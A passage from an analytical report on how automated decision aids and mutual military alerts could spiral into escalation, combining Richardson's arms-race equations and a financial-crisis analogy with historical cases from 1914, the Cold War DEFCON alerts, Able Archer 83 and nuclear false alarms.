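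Treating copies as independent also makes a system severely overconfident. Bara had a small model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo. With one estimate, a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, combined as if they were independent, the range narrowed and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, the assumption of independence was true and did no harm.

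These experiments test only how models assess evidence, and they use artificial questions. In the first two, the researchers also told the models how the reports were related. A strong model in Tarn's headquarters could calculate correctly with either 2% or 90%, but someone would have to tell it which figure to use.

Double counting can also happen inside one headquarters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents sharing a model family, a set of documents or an upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. If three of Tarn's offices give the same photograph to the same model, the minister may receive three assessments worth little more than one.

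Even if Tarn's aid counted the evidence correctly, Tarn could still have reason to respond. Orsa's aircraft may now be ready to fly at short notice, so an attack could do Tarn more damage than before. If that doubled *L*, Tarn's threshold would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the aid might recommend a further precaution even though its estimate of the chance of attack had barely changed. Tarn would then face a security dilemma without having misjudged Orsa's intentions. Double counting makes the dilemma worse by leading Tarn to believe that Orsa will probably attack.

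### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe reactions like these in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms *a* and *b* measure fatigue and expense, which hold a state back more as its own arms increase. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are grievances, positive for a dissatisfied state and negative for a contented one.

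Neither level changes when

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

This balance is stable if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the two states' restraint outweighs their reactions to each other. A small disturbance changes over time as e^(λ*t*), where λ solves λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, both solutions are negative and the disturbance fades. If *ab* is less than *kl*, one solution is positive and the disturbance grows.

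Grievances do not appear in the stability condition. So two contented states can still have an arms race if they react strongly enough to each other, as the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

Richardson tested his equations on the alliances that went to war in 1914. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million on defence in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. If the two alliances reacted alike, a graph of the yearly increase against total spending should be a straight line. It was very nearly straight, with a slope that implied an unstable race, but it had only four points. Smith adds that spending could grow in the same way because of pressures inside each country, or because both sides were reacting to a third party.

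Later researchers have found limited support for Richardson's equations. They fitted military spending by India and Pakistan fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. A runaway arms race could also end in bankruptcy without a war. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That description would fit an officer who accepts every recommendation from a decision aid better than a cabinet that debates for a week.

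### The round-trip gain

Alerts come in steps, so a simpler version suits them better. Tarn takes a first step of size 1. Each state then answers the other's latest step with one *k* times as large, and neither stands down. Orsa's first step is *k* and Tarn's next is *k*², so the round-trip gain is *k*².

| Round trips completed | Tarn's latest step, *k* = 0.8 | Tarn's total alert, *k* = 0.8 | Tarn's latest step, *k* = 1.1 | Tarn's total alert, *k* = 1.1 |
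|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 0.005 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 52 |

At *k* = 0.8 the gain is 0.64, and the steps soon become too small to matter. The exchange is stable, but Tarn's alert settles at about 2.8, nearly three times the level it first chose, and Orsa's at about 2.2. Richardson's formula for the balance gives the same result if *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.8, Tarn's grievance is 1 and Orsa's is 0.

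At *k* = 1.1 the gain is 1.21, so each of Tarn's steps is 21% larger than the one before. After 12 round trips the latest step is roughly ten times the first, and the total of all the steps is much larger.

If the two states react differently, the gain is the product of their responses. If Tarn answers each step with one 1.1 times as large and Orsa with one 0.8 times as large, the gain is 0.88 and the exchange settles. One restrained state can therefore stop a spiral that two states like Tarn would sustain.

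Testing one aid alone cannot reveal the gain, because the gain also depends on the rival. Both aids in this example could pass a test of how many attacks they detect and how many false alarms they raise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers test AI systems in isolation. It explains that systems that adapt to one another can form dangerous feedback loops, and that errors that are acceptable in one system can compound across several.

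The outcome also depends on what each side reacts to. Richardson tried another version in which a state responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. That version always settles as long as both states feel some fatigue or expense. He thought it was incomplete, because arms races do happen. Applied to alerts, this version implies that a state trying only to match its rival is much safer to face than one that answers every move with a new move of its own.

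### Twelve days or two hours

The gain does not depend on how long a round trip takes. If each takes a day, 12 round trips take 12 days, by which time Orsa's exercise may be over and a diplomat has had time to ask about the fuel trucks. At ten minutes each, they take two hours, and Tarn's cabinet may still be assembling. Faster software can make a spiral more dangerous without making either state more suspicious, because it leaves people less time to calm things down.

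Only some precautions can happen within two hours. A headquarters can raise an alert level or order crews to their aircraft within minutes, and the rival may pick up the radio traffic. Reservists take days to arrive, and a satellite has to pass overhead before it can photograph them. A two-hour spiral would consist mostly of orders and changes in alert level, but those orders could start a mobilization that continued long afterwards.

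However, slower reactions are not always safer. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) add a delay to Richardson's equations and conclude that putting off decisions makes an arms race worse. Even when *ab* is greater than *kl*, a long enough delay makes the two sides' levels swing up and down instead of settling. For two identical states, their formula gives a maximum stable delay of π / (2(*a* + *k*)), which is about 21 hours if *a* is 1 per day and *k* is 0.8 per day.

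This result depends on each state reacting late to its own level as well as to its rival's. If a state always knows its own level and only learns its rival's late, the original condition is enough for stability, however long the delay. The danger comes from acting on old information about one's own forces, such as ordering more aircraft to disperse because nobody has reported that the last order went through. Pausing to find out why Orsa moved does not create that danger.

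### What would stop the growth?

An alert cannot grow fiftyfold, because alert scales have a maximum level. The American DEFCON scale has only four steps above normal readiness. If one unit in the model were one such step, Tarn would reach the maximum during its third round trip at *k* = 1.1. The spiral would then stop growing, with both states at full alert.

Fixed steps can also change the gain. A state that wants to respond at 0.8 of a level must choose a full level or nothing. If both states always round up, the gain rises from 0.64 to 1 and the exchange no longer dies away. If either state rounds down, the exchange stops at once.

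Costs and fatigue have the opposite effect. Crews tire, aircraft need maintenance and reservists are missing from their jobs, so *C* grows the longer an alert lasts. If it rose to five times its original value, Tarn's threshold would go from 1% to 4.8%. An aid that had counted the evidence correctly would still put the chance of attack at 4.5%, so it would then recommend standing down, but an aid that had reached 68% would recommend staying on alert.

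A state cannot react to a precaution it never sees. Suppose Orsa and Tarn each respond to every step they notice with one 1.1 times as large, but Orsa notices only half of Tarn's steps. Orsa's average response falls to 0.55, and the gain over a full round of responses falls from 1.21 to about 0.6, so the responses shrink on average instead of growing. Better surveillance could therefore start a spiral that poor surveillance would have prevented, even if every new report were accurate.

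People can also break the loop by refusing a recommendation or waiting for an explanation. The model holds *k* fixed, but a leader's response may change during a crisis. Fear of war might lead a government to react more strongly to each new report, or to stop and telephone its rival. The equations do not determine which is more likely.

### A comparison with financial markets

Financial markets already contain many automated systems that react to one another, and markets can fall suddenly, as in the "flash crash" of 2010. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, note that researchers have implicated algorithmic trading in flash crashes. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten some crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

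Their argument rests on a theoretical model in which each investor must "run", by selling or withdrawing money, or "stay". Running pays nothing. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if the financial system survives. The system fails if the share of investors who run is greater than its resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Human investors who try to run succeed with probability *q*, while AI investors always get out in time. If *m* is the share of investors that are AI systems, a crisis occurs when resilience is below

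(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *m*)*q* + *m*]

Suppose *c* is half of *b* and humans get out 60% of the time. With only human investors, the system fails if its resilience is below 0.3. If half the investors are AI systems, it fails below 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive with only human investors but collapse with the mixed group, even though no investor had become more pessimistic. The AI systems can leave faster, which gives everyone else more reason to leave early.

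In the model, the more precise information AI provides means fewer needless runs when the system is sound, but more complete ones when it is weak. AI investors may also act alike because they learned from similar data. Two rival militaries could have that problem too if both trained their software on the same few histories of how wars began.

Tarn is like an investor who fears being the last to withdraw, and both have an advantage if they move first. But a bank run is damaging in itself, while two states can go on full alert and then stand down without firing a shot. Traders can also sell much faster than a military can move an aircraft. And financial authorities can step in during a panic, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann want them to set up emergency facilities that start automatically. Nobody has that kind of authority over Tarn and Orsa, so the two states would have to agree on any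 pause themselves.

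## Have mutual alerts and mobilizations escalated in the past?

Historians cannot calculate the round-trip gain for a real pair of rivals, because governments have seldom raised alerts against each other and usually kept their reasons secret when they did. But records from a few crises show whether one side noticed the other's precaution, how it responded and what happened next. People did nearly all the assessing in these crises, though the Soviet Union used a computer model in the 1980s. The cases therefore provide evidence about how governments respond to each other's alerts, but little about software.

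### July 1914

Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914, almost four weeks after a Bosnian Serb had assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne. Russia backed Serbia and took its first precaution on 26 July by beginning the "Period Preparatory to War" set out in its regulations. Officers cancelled leave, brought troops back from summer camps and called up some reservists near the frontier, all without announcing a mobilization. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, hoped these steps would deter Austria. The generals wanted a head start because Russia had long distances to cover and slow railways.

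German consuls, border officials and agents soon reported the activity, though they couldn't tell how far it would go. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The next day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned Sazonov that further Russian steps would force Germany to mobilize. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization that day, cancelled it in the evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, and settled for a partial one against Austria. His generals protested that this would disrupt a general mobilization if they needed one later. On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov persuaded the tsar to order general mobilization. Germany had confirmation by about noon on 31 July and gave Russia twelve hours to stop. On 1 August Germany mobilized and declared war on Russia.

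Mobilization meant different things in Russia and Germany. A mobilized Russian army could wait behind its own frontier, as Nicholas assured Wilhelm it would. Germany planned to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilizing and to defeat France before the Russians were ready. The German army could not mobilize fully and then wait, so Germany could match Russia's precaution only by starting a war.

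Many writers have concluded that in 1914 the mobilization timetables led Europe into a war that nobody wanted. Van Evera (1984) blamed a mistaken and growing belief among Europeans that attackers would win and that wars would be short, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a growing advantage.

Marc Trachtenberg's *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (winter 1990–91) disputes the idea that the war was inadvertent and argues that the political leaders understood what they were doing. Sazonov knew that a general mobilization would almost certainly bring war with Germany, and he pressed for it because he had concluded that war was coming anyway. The generals pushed hard, but the civilians never lost control of the decision. Other historians, such as Fritz Fischer and John Röhl, put more weight on German intentions. Germany had promised to support Austria on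 5 and 6 July, knowing that Russia might fight. At the end of the month its leaders delayed their own mobilization until Russia had announced one, so that Russia would look like the aggressor. On this reading, Germany wasn't caught in a precaution spiral, because it was waiting to use Russia's mobilization as a pretext.

Trachtenberg makes a strong case against the claim that leaders stumbled into war without knowing what mobilization meant. His argument still allows for a smaller effect, in which one side's warnings push the other toward mobilizing. Germany's warnings had helped persuade Sazonov that war was unavoidable, and he told the tsar that it would be dangerous to meet such a war unready.

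An earlier crisis makes the timetables look less decisive. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge Blog, 2014), a discussion among three historians including Röhl, considers how governments had managed previous Balkan crises without a general war. In the autumn of 1912, Russia kept a whole class of conscripts in service after their term had ended, and Austria reinforced its province bordering Russia. The two armies faced each other all winter, until the governments agreed in March 1913 to reduce their forces. The railways and the faith in attack were much the same as in 1914, but Austria had not yet decided to fight Serbia.

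### Three American alerts

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop further weapons shipments. American forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3. Two days later the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air and scattered other bombers to civilian airports. Its commander, Thomas Power, spoke to his units over an uncoded radio channel, so the Soviets could hear that the bombers were ready.

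Moscow took much smaller steps. On 23 October it announced that it had cancelled leave and postponed discharges in its rocket, air-defence and submarine forces, and the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with Eastern Europe, raised its readiness. American intelligence saw no rush to prepare Soviet bombers or missiles for war. Moscow may have held back out of weakness as well as prudence. It had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and preparing them visibly might have invited the attack it feared. In a letter of 26 October, Khrushchev told Kennedy that they were pulling on two ends of a knotted rope, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would become. He agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba on 28 October, but Power's bombers stayed on high alert well into November.

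The most dangerous moments of the Cuban missile crisis had little to do with alert levels. On 27 October, for example, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately.

In 1973 the Soviet Union took the first visible step. On 24 October, after Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that he might act alone if the Americans wouldn't join him in sending troops. American intelligence had seen Soviet airborne divisions go on alert, and the transport aircraft that could carry them had stopped flying supplies to the Arab states. Kissinger and other officials met that night while Nixon slept and ordered DEFCON 3 shortly before midnight, expecting Moscow to notice quickly.

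The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, discussed the alert the next day. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Kremlin meetings during the war, later recalled that the members were puzzled and angry because they hadn't expected such a reaction to Brezhnev's letter. Some wanted to mobilize troops. Brezhnev suggested not responding at all and letting Nixon cool down, and his colleagues agreed that Egypt and Syria weren't worth a war with the United States. The United Nations voted that day for a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet soldiers, and Washington soon began to lower its alert.

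Smithsonian Magazine counts only four worldwide DEFCON increases, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001. The last followed the 11 September attacks. When Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, called Vladimir Putin to explain it, he told her that Russia already knew and was standing down its own forces. The American alert had led Russia to lower its readiness. Putin did not have to guess the reason for the alert because he had seen the attacks on television.

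### RYaN and its computer

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, began RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise attack by the United States and its NATO allies. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest American study of the programme and the alarm around it. The board examined hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials for the review, which was secret until the US government declassified it in 2015.

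In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB offices in NATO countries to watch for preparations for an attack and to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. It expected an attack to follow a preliminary Western decision by only seven to ten days. Possible indicators included full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. KGB officers in London didn't believe that an attack was coming, but they sent alarming reports because headquarters wanted them. Some of the evidence that seemed to confirm Moscow's fear therefore existed only because Moscow had asked for it.

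RYaN also had a computer model of the balance of power, the closest thing in these cases to a modern decision aid. The Advisory Board found that the KGB had put it into use in 1979. About 200 employees supplied it with data on 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, reportedly based on what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model fixed the United States' score at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortable at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

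KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger, so they counted a weak Soviet economy as a warning of war, whatever Washington intended. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. The board suspected that the results impressed Politburo members, most of whom had trained as engineers, but found no sign that anyone had tied military plans to the score.

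*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies to argue that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. It belonged to a KGB research institute, and the Warsaw Pact services did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the NATO exercise that supposedly set off the alarm, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought it a "burdensome waste of time". The board's account and Miles's are partly compatible, since the KGB may have been running its model of the balance while still designing the larger system for analysing indicators. Neither the board nor Miles found that the computer triggered an alert.

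### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise used new procedures, and its simulated forces moved from normal readiness through each alert phase instead of starting at general alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. In the same series of exercises, 170 flights had flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

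The Soviets expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November. On the evening of 2 November they put their fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and have it ready within 30 minutes. From 4 to 10 November they stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

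On the morning of 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, read about the alert in East Germany. The State Department published his January 1989 account in an official history (2021) and deleted it in 2025 after a court case over the original document, but the National Security Archive (2025) has republished it. His analysts were worried that a squadron at Neuruppin had asked to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance, which suggested that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

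Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to wait, because there was too little evidence.

Perroots learned more about the Soviet alert later. In December a second report described a simultaneous alert in Poland that had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". American analysts had missed the halt in Soviet flying for about a week, partly because it ran through a weekend and a Soviet holiday. In 1985 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had secretly worked for Britain, described RYaN to Western intelligence. Perroots learned that Moscow's analysts had expected a Western attack to begin from an alert state called Orange, which NATO was simulating when he gave his advice. If Minter had armed his own aircraft, the Soviets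 would have seen real preparations at the stage when they expected an attack.

Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known all this in November. CIA officials who reviewed his account noted that he believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons, and that he worried another officer might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

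### How frightened were the Soviets?

The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". It was less certain how deep the fear went. Some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO attack, but US intelligence had found no large-scale preparations for war.

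Miles argues that no one in the Soviet leadership expected an attack during Able Archer. East German intelligence knew the outline of the exercise in advance, and its best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but it held none over Able Archer, and its next regular meeting, on 15 November, dealt with domestic business. The claim that Moscow suspected an attack under cover of the exercise comes mainly from Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram that nobody has found in the archives. Miles also finds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes. Leaders who feared an attack would probably have kept it in place.

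The alert's end date is uncertain, since the Advisory Board could say only that the Soviets had withdrawn it by 11 November. Former Soviet officials had reasons to deny a panic, and Gordievsky had reasons to tell a dramatic story. A Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. But Miles has the better evidence about the Politburo, and the record falls well short of showing that the world nearly had a nuclear war in November 1983.

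Even on his account, Soviet commanders saw a large exercise and raised the readiness of real aircraft, partly to remind NATO that they were prepared. American intelligence then saw armed aircraft, and General Minter asked whether he should respond. A precaution spiral could have started there without anyone in the Politburo expecting an attack. This half of a mutual escalation is well documented, and it went no further because Minter took Perroots's advice.

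### Alert systems that watch each other

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, published the same year, Paul Bracken, an American specialist in military command, had described how such an exchange might continue. Each superpower had connected its sensors so closely to its forces that, in a crisis, the two militaries could behave like parts of one system, each reacting to the other's alerts almost at once. Bracken compared the result to the mobilizations of 1914.

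Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, examined the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 and found that leaders didn't always know what their orders would set in motion. In 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wanted to raise readiness quietly, but the public soon noticed the resulting alert. Sagan accepted that leaders might still need to raise alerts to protect vulnerable forces. But he warned against assuming that the Soviets would always hold back, because they had grown much stronger since 1962.

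Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that both superpowers had come to rely on launch on warning. Leitenberg (1995), in a survey of fifty years of nuclear weapons, connects Sagan and Blair with the idea of "cascading accidents" during a crisis. By this reasoning, two alerts could still be dangerous after they stopped escalating, because either side might mistake a false alarm for the attack it expected.

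No crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the repeated exchange of alerts that Bracken described, though all three writers knew how the alert systems worked and their arguments are plausible.

### How often did rivals match an alert?

Armies facing each other across a land border have matched precautions more readily. In the winter of 1986–87, India held an enormous exercise called Brasstacks near its border with Pakistan. Pakistan kept its troops in the field after their own exercises and moved its reserves closer to the border. In January, India rushed soldiers to its side of the border. The two governments then held talks and agreed in early February to start pulling back. The crisis was probably the closest case to a pure precaution spiral since 1945, although some historians suspect that Indian commanders wanted to provoke Pakistan.

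| Crisis | Visible step | Rival's answer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–13 | Russia keeps conscripts in service | Austria reinforces its border | Both reduce their forces by agreement |
| July 1914 | Russia prepares, then mobilizes | Germany mobilizes | War |
| October 1962 | US forces at DEFCON 3, bombers at DEFCON 2 | A limited Soviet rise in readiness | The leaders make a deal |
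| October 1973 | Soviet airborne divisions on alert | US forces at DEFCON 3 | Moscow decides not to respond |
| November 1983 | NATO holds a nuclear exercise | Soviet air forces on alert | US air forces do not respond |
| 1986–87 | India holds a large exercise | Pakistan moves its reserves | India moves troops, then both withdraw |
| September 2001 | US forces at DEFCON 3 | Russia stands its forces down | No crisis between them |

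Rivals fully matched each other's steps in three of these seven cases, and one of the three ended in war. These counts can't be read as a rate, because the cases are all famous crises, and a pair of alerts that faded after a weekend would probably have left few records. The American alerts of 1962 and 1973 are also imperfect tests, because Washington wanted Moscow to notice them. Sagan and Suri find in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon aimed his secret alert of 1969 at Hanoi as well as Moscow. A government may ignore a move that it recognises as a threat, yet respond to a quiet dispersal that it can't explain.

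The reasons for restraint varied. In 1973 the Politburo discussed a mobilization and rejected it. In 1962 Khrushchev wanted to avoid war and also had too few missiles to match the American alert. In 1912–13 and 1987 the sequence lasted for months, which gave diplomats time to work.

Perroots's advice in 1983 reflected some judgement and a good deal of ignorance. He correctly guessed why the Soviets had gone on alert, but he had no guidance on how frightened they might be, and the most alarming report reached him a month late. A modern system that combined the reports from East Germany and Poland within minutes would have given Minter a more accurate picture of the Soviet aircraft and a stronger reason to arm his own.

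## What stopped past false alarms from becoming attacks?

Perroots and Minter had to interpret Soviet aircraft that really were armed, but other officers have had to interpret reports of missiles that did not exist. Five such alarms between 1960 and 1995 show what made people doubt the warnings and which precautions they took while still unsure. These cases test the first steps of the chain, from a sensor's report to one side's first precaution. The evidence is best for the three American alarms, because the US government has declassified memos and official histories about them. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian alarms rely more on what participants said afterwards.

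### The moon over Greenland

The first radar of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study. Four days later its beams reached the moon. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent out further pulses, so the equipment could register the echo as coming from a much nearer object.

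No other station could check Thule's report, because the ones in Alaska and Britain were unfinished. Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which planners wanted partly to reduce false alarms. But the system predicted no impact points, and it should have predicted some if the missiles were real. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) both treated the alarm as false, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. Engineers later improved the filtering to keep out radar echoes from the moon.

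Popular accounts are more dramatic than the official history. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9%. An account reproduced by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace site, describes aircraft taking off and crews fuelling missiles. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD commander calls off the alert after learning that Khrushchev is in New York. Khrushchev was there, and somebody may have pointed it out. The official history mentions none of these details, but it covers the episode in only a few sentences, so some of them could still be true. The missile fuelling is the hardest to believe, because SAC treated the alarm as false.

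### A simulated attack on real screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom forwarded within the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

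NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began their alert procedures. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles either. A conference of senior officers dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to say it was confident that no attack was under way.

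Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute from calling Carter about a reported 2,200 incoming missiles when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches.

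Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on "full alert". But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but his memo is probably the better evidence because it was secret and he wrote it within two weeks of the event.

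NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live display in a way investigators could never reproduce. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats another common story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

### A chip that replaced zeros with twos

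NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to other command centres to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and nobody took any precautions.

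The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first display, SAC ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines.

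The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, a Pentagon screen showed 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. Air Force personnel told the senators that every command post had realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

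Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, finds that explanation far too generous, because the conference itself set off more precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

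On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warning reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. A program installed after the first incident to catch the error did not catch it.

The chip probably doesn't explain everything. Podvig points out that extra twos could not have produced the 9,000 missiles that one command centre saw on 28 May or the six that another saw on 6 June. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

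### Sunlight and a research rocket

Stanislav Petrov had to judge the Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 before ground radars could show whether any missiles were coming. The satellites, designed to detect the heat of rocket engines, had registered sunlit clouds as one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction, and the radars then detected no missiles, but he later said he had been far from certain.

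Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, though in popular versions of the story he refuses to do so. If he had reported an attack, the report would still have had to pass through other officers and the political leadership before any launch. No record shows that Soviet forces took visible precautions that night.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. An activated briefcase only lets a president communicate with commanders, and relations with Washington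 were good enough that few Russian officials can have expected an attack, though writers often call this the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

### How common were false warnings?

The American system sorted warnings through three levels of conference call. A missile display conference linked duty officers, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over an 18-month period.

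| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display to evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

A writer could therefore report 3,850 false alarms in 18 months or only four. The larger figure would be misleading because it includes routine conferences about events that nobody considered threatening, including changes to the sensors. The 147 possible threats are a better measure of how often the sensors picked up something that officers had to rule out, which was between one and three times a week.

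The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to spend the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four real missiles in a training exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The simulated attack of November 1979 and the chip failure of 3 June prompted the other two conferences.

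*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists a fifth such conference on 6 June, but Hart and Goldwater's count and Podvig's timeline include only a lower-level conference that day. NORAD spokesmen thought computer and communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of these errors before June 1980. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), Bowsher told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that false events "have not stopped".

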